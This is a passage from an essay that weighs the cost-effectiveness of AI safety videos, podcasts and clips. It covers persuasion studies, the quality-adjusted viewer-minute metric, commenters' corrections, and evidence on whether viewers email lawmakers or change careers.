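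Earlier tests asked people to estimate the risk before and after exposure. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of such risks, showed 500 American and Dutch participants news articles or videos about AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, but they also had different speakers and content, so the format may not be the reason.

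After a follow-up study of 350 Americans in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory thought that trusted news outlets had more effect. But two articles in the same magazine, Time, produced the largest rise and one of the smallest. Yudkowsky's article raised readers' average estimate of the risk by 11 points, while one by two other writers raised it by about four. Yudkowsky is known for being blunt, so this is slight evidence for the direct approach, though only about 50 people read each article.

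The group also asked people to name three possible causes of human extinction, and more of them named AI after reading an article about it. The share who named AI before seeing anything also rose, from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% four months later and 24% in a later survey of 300 people by the Existential Risk Observatory. AI has become a more familiar danger, but so much happened in those years, starting with the arrival of ChatGPT, that nobody can attribute the rise to any particular video.

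### From a survey to a recommendation feed

People in these studies had agreed to pay attention. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 and excluded the answers of anyone who failed the reading test, whereas a TikTok user who loses interest swipes to the next video. If a clip raises an attentive viewer's estimate of the risk by 1.3 points, the average in AI Impacts' main round, and one viewer in five listens to the argument, the average rise across everyone who started the clip is about a quarter of a point. A film that people choose to watch for half an hour could have a much larger effect, though its audience is also more likely to be interested already.

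In two large randomised experiments, reported in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) found that people were more likely to believe something had happened if they saw it on video than if they read about it. Video was only slightly better than text at changing their attitudes, so results from articles and headlines are a reasonable guide to what a video's argument can do. This added credibility is useful when a video shows a real incident, but it is a danger when a dramatic video presents a simulation as if it had happened.

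Most of these experiments measured a single exposure, while people who use recommendation feeds may see many clips over a year. By 2024, many people in Hoes and Gilardi's control group must have already read similar headlines outside the experiment, so the study measured the effect of reading five more. Further clips could slowly add to the effect, or each could do less as people get used to the message. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that small effects build up with repetition. The nearest test of that is Chmel, Kim and colleagues' months-long experiment with progressive-minded creators.

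It is also unclear whether the changes last. The takeover studies all asked for people's views soon after the message. The Existential Risk Observatory says that previous research found about half of such effects persist, but it didn't check this with its own participants. If that figure holds, about three of the seven points in its first study would remain. A second questionnaire a month later, asking about several risks without mentioning the video, would show how much of the change lasted.

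A post or video might have a sleeper effect, meaning that it becomes more persuasive with time. The gap Hovland and Weiss found between trusted and distrusted sources closed partly because students who had distrusted a source came to agree with its article more. Someone who laughs at a takeover clip because a stranger made it might likewise remember the claim later but forget its source.

A sleeper effect can only happen if the viewer took in the argument. It also helps only speakers whom viewers distrust, because the students who had trusted the source became less persuaded over time. It doesn't justify posting more clips, because a daily series from the same creator would keep reminding viewers who was speaking, and the effect depends on them forgetting that.

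## What the attention costs and whether viewers act

Funders who want the public to understand AI takeover can pay for an expensive film, a podcast or a daily stream of clips. Some judge which is the best value by how long people spend watching, and others by what viewers do afterwards, such as writing to a lawmaker, taking a course or changing careers. Most published figures are for viewing time because it is much easier to measure.

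### A price for a minute of attention

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund ranked AI safety channels by cost. They wanted to do for AI safety what GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good a donation does, had done for global health. Manifund funds videos of this kind and was thinking of funding more, so it had an interest in the answer. The unit that Abramovitch proposes is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM:

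QAVM = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the watch time in viewer-minutes, where one viewer-minute is one person watching for one minute. The other three are scores that Abramovitch chose after watching a lot of the channels.

| Score | What it measures | Usual range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | How much the average viewer matters, compared with a random person anywhere | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 | Perhaps a billion if the only viewer is the US president |
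| Fidelity | How much a minute is worth, compared with a minute of a typical Robert Miles video | 0.01 to 10 | 0.5 if you would swap two minutes of it for one of Miles's |
| Alignment | How well the message fits what the funder wants to say | −1 to 1 | If the funder wants career changes, perhaps 0.5 for "pause AI" |

The three scores are multiplied, so if one person sets each score twice as high as another does, their result will be eight times as high. Abramovitch calls alignment perhaps the most subjective of the three and invites readers to put their own numbers into his spreadsheet.

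Abramovitch divides the result by cost, which sensibly includes unpaid work at the rate the creator could earn elsewhere, since few people can work unpaid indefinitely. He also subtracts income from advertisements and sponsors, which makes channels that already earn money look more cost-effective. The podcast Cognitive Revolution cost about $750,000 over two years by his estimate but earned about $500,000, so he divides by only $250,000. For a channel that broke even, he would be dividing by zero, and he admits that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas.

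### AI in Context's two films

AI in Context has published enough data to check the first part of the formula. By late December 2025, people had watched its *AI 2027* film for 1.4 million hours. The film cost about $160,000, made up of about $50,000 in direct spending and the value of roughly 450 hours of staff time.

1.4 million hours × 60 = 84 million viewer-minutes

84 million ÷ $160,000 = 525 viewer-minutes per dollar

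The figure of 525 minutes per dollar is unadjusted and depends on how the team values its own time. Abramovitch had used an earlier total of $126,000, with a lower staff cost, which would give 667 minutes per dollar. The figure also rises as the film gets more views. 80,000 Hours later reported that it had passed 10 million, which would give about 590 minutes per dollar if the average view stayed the same length.

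The channel's second film, about MechaHitler, cost about $174,000, and people had watched it for 419,000 hours by the same date, or about 144 minutes per dollar. Before it came out, Chana Messinger of the AI in Context team warned people to expect later films to do less well than the first. A funder deciding whether to pay for another film should probably use the average for both, about 327 minutes per dollar, though that average comes from only two films.

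Chen said he might have guessed that many cheap videos would be the best value, but the *AI 2027* film changed his mind. A large budget still doesn't guarantee a good result. Rational Animations told Abramovitch it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels in the ranking combined, and it came eighth.

### How the audience score changes the order

Abramovitch gave Robert Miles's viewers an audience score of 12 and Rational Animations' viewers a 4. No channel's viewers scored below 2. These differences are large enough to change which channel ranks first.

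He originally credited Miles with 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million. Miles replied that this left out the videos he makes with Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, and put the full total at about 144 million. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants, but Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include years of unpaid work. At that cost, a dollar bought 144 minutes of watching. (Computerphile's own spending isn't in the total, so the true figure is lower.)

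Suppose the other two scores are 1 for both Miles and the *AI 2027* film. With an audience score of 12, Miles gets 1,728 QAVM per dollar. The film gets 1,050 if its audience scores 2, which puts it below Miles, and 2,100 if its audience scores 4, which puts it above him. The ranking therefore depends on the score assigned to the film's audience, even when the videos, viewers and money stay the same.

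Miles's audience score of 12 is based mainly on the informal poll in which everyone named him first. Abramovitch asked only about 50 people, three of whom credited Miles with their careers in AI safety. He met most of the 50 at a San Francisco venue popular with people in AI safety and at a weekly social event, and he accepts that this biased the answers. Trazzi also argued that a high score requires Miles's viewers to be unusually likely to be useful to AI safety, while the poll only suggests that people close to AI safety watch him.

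Abramovitch and Chen considered using income instead, which would have given the average American a score of about 7. They decided against it partly because they would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami. That preference makes sense for recruiting researchers, but a campaign for a new law needs voters, and the developer's vote counts as much as the student's. Such a campaign should give most American adults about the same score, which would remove much of Miles's advantage.

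### Advertising and other ways to buy minutes

Abramovitch estimates that good AI safety channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM) per dollar, or two and a half to five hours. He compares this with three simpler ways to buy attention.

| What the money buys | Viewer-minutes per dollar | How he gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Paying people to watch | 10 | A world average income of about $6 an hour |
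| Promoting a video on YouTube | 8 | 3 cents for about 15 seconds |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | 8 | $8 million for 120 million viewers |

Comparing the range of 150 to 300 with the Super Bowl's 8 isn't quite fair, because only the first figure includes the quality scores. (When Abramovitch triples the Super Bowl figure because its viewers are American, it becomes 24.) Minutes without those scores give a better comparison. By that measure, the *AI 2027* film still got about 65 times as many minutes per dollar as YouTube promotion, and the MechaHitler film about 18 times as many.

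Advertising is more predictable, though. A film gets cheap minutes only if YouTube recommends it, and a film that flops costs about as much as a hit. The ranking mostly covers channels that found an audience, so it leaves out money spent on projects that collapsed. It also measures average results per dollar already spent, while a funder needs to know what an additional dollar would achieve. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said he would be "pretty shocked" if advertisements reached equally good viewers, since those viewers didn't choose to watch. Chen agreed but thought advertisements might be better at reaching people who had never heard the argument, who are often the intended audience of a campaign about takeover.

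Articles may also be cheap. In the discussion under Abramovitch's analysis, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory estimated that its work with newspapers and magazines yielded 254 minutes of reading per dollar. He multiplied his estimate of readers, based mostly on circulation figures, by 57 seconds for a short article and 123 seconds for a long one. He admits the numbers may be too high. Many people who get a newspaper never open a given article.

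Abramovitch and Chen found the best value in creators who earn money from their work (Species and Cognitive Revolution) and in well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short-form content did worse. But Cognitive Revolution is a podcast, and the *AI 2027* film runs slightly over 30 minutes. When commenters pressed him, Abramovitch called his preference for 5 to 30 minutes "a very weak claim" and said the sample was too small. He guessed that a random beginner would get about as many viewer-minutes from short clips as from a podcast.

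### Trazzi's corrections

Michaël Trazzi, who posts the AI clips on TikTok, objected the next day that the correct figure for his clips was 389 minutes per dollar, not the 18 in the ranking. He said Abramovitch had understated his watch time about tenfold and had counted $24,000 in costs, when the clips had used only four weeks of a $2,000-a-week grant.

Trazzi called both figures QAVM, but they are almost certainly plain viewer-minutes, because he later compared 160 viewer-minutes per dollar with the same 18. The 160 comes from dividing the 4.15 million minutes people spent watching the clips over 13 weeks by a compromise cost of $26,000. Abramovitch had rejected the $8,000 because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, and the unpaid weeks had a cost too. Including them brought the total to $26,000, and Trazzi agreed that he could use that figure.

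Trazzi seems to be right about the viewer-minutes, though Abramovitch was right about the cost. Abramovitch had asked Trazzi for viewer-minutes but received only views, so he estimated the minutes by multiplying views by an average length and a guess at the share watched. Abramovitch said he was happy to take corrections but denied making data errors, and he doesn't appear to have said whether he would adopt the new total. Chen thanked Trazzi for the corrections and said he wanted a public database that creators could correct themselves.

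The two men also disagreed about quality. Abramovitch gave the TikTok clips a combined score of 0.1, while Trazzi gave them 1.0.

| Version | Viewer-minutes per dollar | QAVM per dollar, Abramovitch's score | QAVM per dollar, Trazzi's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Trazzi's first correction | 389 | 39 | 389 |
| Corrected minutes, $26,000 cost | 160 | 16 | 160 |

Measured by minutes watched, without adjusting for quality, the clips do slightly better than the MechaHitler film. They just reach the range for good channels with Trazzi's quality score, but fall far short of it with Abramovitch's. How well short-form content does therefore depends almost entirely on how much a minute of it is worth, and the two scores differ tenfold on that.

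Most of that disagreement concerns fidelity. Abramovitch thinks clips of other people's interviews convey a message poorly. Trazzi replied that most of his watch time comes from clips of one to four minutes, long enough for an expert to finish a thought. He first claimed a fidelity score of 0.9 but halved it after Nanda objected that people scroll through TikTok without properly engaging. He also wanted a higher audience score, because 88% of his viewers are over 25 and 61% are over 35. Those ages support his case for a higher score but conflict with his hope of reaching younger people.

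Abramovitch's low score is easier to defend for Trazzi's clips than for short-form content in general. Trazzi's most popular clips were about Eric Schmidt's predictions and the privacy of ChatGPT logs, so they explained little about takeover. A good two-minute clip about why an AI might resist shutdown would deserve a higher score. It might also cost more to make, since Trazzi saved money by using interviews that somebody else had paid for.

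Trazzi also thought the ranking overrated podcasts. For channels that hadn't sent their data, Abramovitch assumed that the average view covered 33% of a video. Trazzi's own most viewed podcasts averaged 12%, and using that figure would cut a podcast's estimated minutes by nearly two-thirds. The ranking also listed 17 million views for the FLI podcast, but that was the total for the whole FLI channel, which includes popular films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi counted about 1 million for the podcast alone. If he is right on both points, the estimate of the podcast's minutes was about 47 times too high. Abramovitch confirmed that he had used the whole channel and agreed that the estimate was very uncertain. He didn't replace the 33% because he preferred to wait for creators' real numbers.

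Paid promotion can make this error much worse. If a podcast pays 3 cents for someone to watch 15 seconds of a two-hour episode, the 33% assumption counts this as 40 minutes of viewing. A dollar then appears to buy more than 1,300 minutes when it buys about eight. Overall, Trazzi's corrections make long podcasts look worse and clips look better.

### Whether every minute is worth the same

The formula counts the fortieth minute of a film as much as the first. Jeff Kaufman, one of the commenters, doubted this and said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, even though the hour-long option produces more viewer-minutes (240 million versus 200 million). He added that the finding against short-form videos came mostly from the choice of metric.

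Abramovitch said he might make the same choice, but he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. That implies a minute of a short video is worth between 1.2 and 1.8 minutes of a long one of the same quality. So he accepts that later minutes are worth a little less, but thinks the difference is too small to matter.

Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought it was large. He suggested valuing a view by the logarithm of the minutes watched, which would make the step from one minute to ten worth as much as the step from ten to a hundred. He couldn't calculate this because creators don't have watch times for individual viewers, so he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's clips came first with 217, ahead of AI in Context with 36 and Miles with 7. When Dickens took the geometric mean of views and minutes, the clips fell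 to fifth, but he was using the old figure of 18 minutes per dollar. With the newer figure of 160, they would come first again.

Views per dollar overstates the value of clips as much as minutes per dollar overstates the value of films, because a person who scrolls past after a second counts as a full view. Neither ranking is enough to decide which format is the better value.

Drew Spartz of Species decided against short-form content because its creators "famously have very little ability to influence their audience." He wrote that they struggle to get viewers to buy a product or join a Discord server, let alone join a protest. He pointed out that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a short-form view than for a view of a longer video.

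Spartz knows this market well, although he also makes long videos for a living. His prices are per view, not per minute. If people watch a clip for 20 seconds and a film for ten minutes, the film gets 30 times as much attention, so a price 10 to 100 times higher is roughly what you would expect if every minute were worth the same. His own videos suggest that later minutes may be worth less. He earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, which he attributes to how many advertisements YouTube shows. Advertising prices are also only indirect evidence of whether viewers will write to a lawmaker.

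Matt Brooks, another commenter, thinks "basically no one takes action from any video", even a good 30-minute one. He values clips because they may lead the feed to show someone more AI safety videos. However, likes and shares seem to change TikTok's recommendations very little. Brooks also suspects that many podcast listeners are already convinced.

### What an hour of watching is worth

A commenter called lilly compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a malaria charity hands out. Donors pay for nets because there is good evidence they prevent malaria. Nobody has comparable evidence that minutes of AI video lead to anything. Abramovitch largely accepts this. He says that funders are really trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government, and that minutes are an imperfect proxy.

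The AI in Context team estimates that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people the organisation wants to reach, and they engage less deeply. But they would probably also have been less likely to find 80,000 Hours on their own.

The *AI 2027* film cost about 11 cents per hour of watching, and therefore between 34 cents and $34 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. The team says that even the worst case is towards the cheap end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile in its other programmes, but it doesn't give those programmes' costs. The top of the range is a hundred times the bottom, which is a bigger gap than the one between the film and YouTube advertising, so how much an hour of watching is worth matters more than how much it costs.

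In December 2025, the team said its biggest open question was how much impact it was having. It wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but wasn't sure what. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), published in March, still describes the video programme by its views, releases and new staff. By contrast, the update gives placement figures for the job board. A survey of 91 employers found about 181 new placements that 80,000 Hours attributes to the board.

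According to the same update, visits to the 80,000 Hours website fell in 2025, mainly because the organisation spent less on marketing its newsletter. The *AI 2027* film got millions of views that year. Some viewers must have followed its links, but evidently too few to make up for the reduced marketing.

### Counting clicks

The founder of Lens Academy, an AI safety course, wants creators to stop judging themselves by views. He writes a creator's impact as views × impact per view, and thinks that a view has an impact only if it leads someone to act. Since creators can't follow viewers home, he suggests counting clicks on a useful link:

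clicks = views × share of viewers who click

A link at the start of a video will probably drive some viewers away but get more clicks from those who stay. The founder therefore recommends counting total clicks per month, which also leaves room for videos without links that are meant only to build an audience.

He would prefer the link to lead to a course like his own, because he thinks people are more likely to donate, protest or sign letters after studying the subject for 25 hours. That is plausible, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. He also thinks creators needn't worry about what happens after the click if the link leads somewhere good. This seems too optimistic, because most people who click on a free course will never finish it. He does warn against replacing a useful request with an easier one that gets more clicks.

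Trazzi made a similar proposal in *Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos*. He would replace minutes in the formula with successful calls to action per view. Views then cancel out, leaving the number of actions multiplied by the three quality scores. But a video with no call to action would score zero, even if it was the first step towards someone's career in AI safety. Trazzi says the approach might be short-sighted for that reason.

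### Messages to lawmakers

The clearest case of viewers acting comes from Siliconversations, a fairly unknown YouTube channel in May 2025. Its video explained how quickly people can email a representative about AI risk with a tool from ControlAI. According to *Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos*, people sent more than 2,000 emails after at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views.

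ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails than Siliconversations' video. Trazzi heard this from people at both organisations and gives no figure. Even 2,000 emails would be only 0.14 per 100 views. He thinks Siliconversations did better because its whole video urged people to send an email, instead of discussing AI risk in general and leaving a link in the comments.

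The 2.5% is the number of emails divided by the number of views, so it isn't the share of viewers who acted, because one person can send several emails. ControlAI reports that in 2025 more than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, or about five each. If the Siliconversations viewers did the same, about 375 people wrote, or roughly one for every 210 views.

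ControlAI has since raised its total to more than 195,000 messages. It doesn't say how many came from each of the 14 videos it made with creators in its 2025 campaign, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, the SciShow episode produced more messages than a smaller video. Some messages must also have come from its mailing list and other publicity. ControlAI could probably tell these sources apart by giving each creator a separate link.

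Lawmakers also have to take notice. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list won it about 5 to 10 supporters in Parliament, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. That is a small part of the more than 110 British lawmakers who supported the campaign. ControlAI says that about half of the lawmakers it briefs in person go on to support it. At that rate, 10 to 20 briefings would win as many supporters as the emails did.

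But the emails may have helped get some of those meetings. ControlAI says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that progress became easier after it had 40 to 50 supporters. By then, more constituents were writing, which made the issue more prominent, but lawmakers were also introducing ControlAI to their colleagues. The group can't separate the two effects, and it has a good reason to tell constituents that their emails matter.

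### Two videos with different jobs

Course sign-ups would show the same conflict between attention and action. In the made-up example below, video A is a general film about AI takeover that ends with a link to a free course. Video B mostly explains why someone should take the course.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Average time watched | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
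| Viewer-minutes | 6,000,000 | 320,000 |
| Viewers who click | 0.1%, or 1,000 | 2.5%, or 2,000 |
| Clickers who sign up | 5%, or 50 | 10%, or 200 |
| Cost | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 300 | 80 |
| Cost per sign-up | $400 | $20 |

A funder would choose A to maximize minutes, since it gets nearly four times as many per dollar, or B to maximize sign-ups, since each one costs a twentieth as much. Even for sign-ups, B could be the worse choice if its 200 students quit in the first week and A's 50 finish the course.

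B's results may also depend on videos like A. Some of B's viewers might have clicked only because they had seen something like A a few months earlier, in which case part of the effect attributed to B belongs to A. A second film like A could reach a million new viewers, while a second video like B might bring no new sign-ups because everyone willing to sign up already has.

### Careers and course sign-ups

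Changing careers is a much bigger step than sending an email, and it is the main success people attribute to Robert Miles. But the evidence consists of personal stories. If the three people who told Abramovitch that Miles had led them into AI safety were the only ones, each career change would have cost about $333,000. The real number of people is almost certainly higher, since Abramovitch asked only about 50. It is harder to know how many would have found the field anyway. People who enjoy technical videos about AI probably have a good chance of coming across AI safety eventually.

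Careers also change slowly. Abramovitch thinks people often engage for one to three years before they make a major change. A funder who judged a takeover video after six months by how many careers it had changed would probably conclude, perhaps wrongly, that it had failed. By the time someone changes jobs, they may have watched dozens of videos and read several books, and they may credit whichever one they remember best.

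No AI safety course seems to have published how many of its students came from a particular video. Trazzi says that an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who warns about AI, led many people to join PauseAI, but gives no number. He also suggests that 80,000 Hours could check whether traffic to its career advice rose after Miles linked to it, and that ControlAI could do the same for its collaborations. Neither appears to have published results.

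Courses could collect better evidence by asking new students where they first heard about AI risk and what made them sign up that day. They could then give some credit to a clip that someone saw a year earlier, and also see which requests work. Because memories are unreliable, courses should also record which link each student followed. They would also need to report how many students finished, because a creator who gets many clicks may be sending them students who leave after the first lesson.
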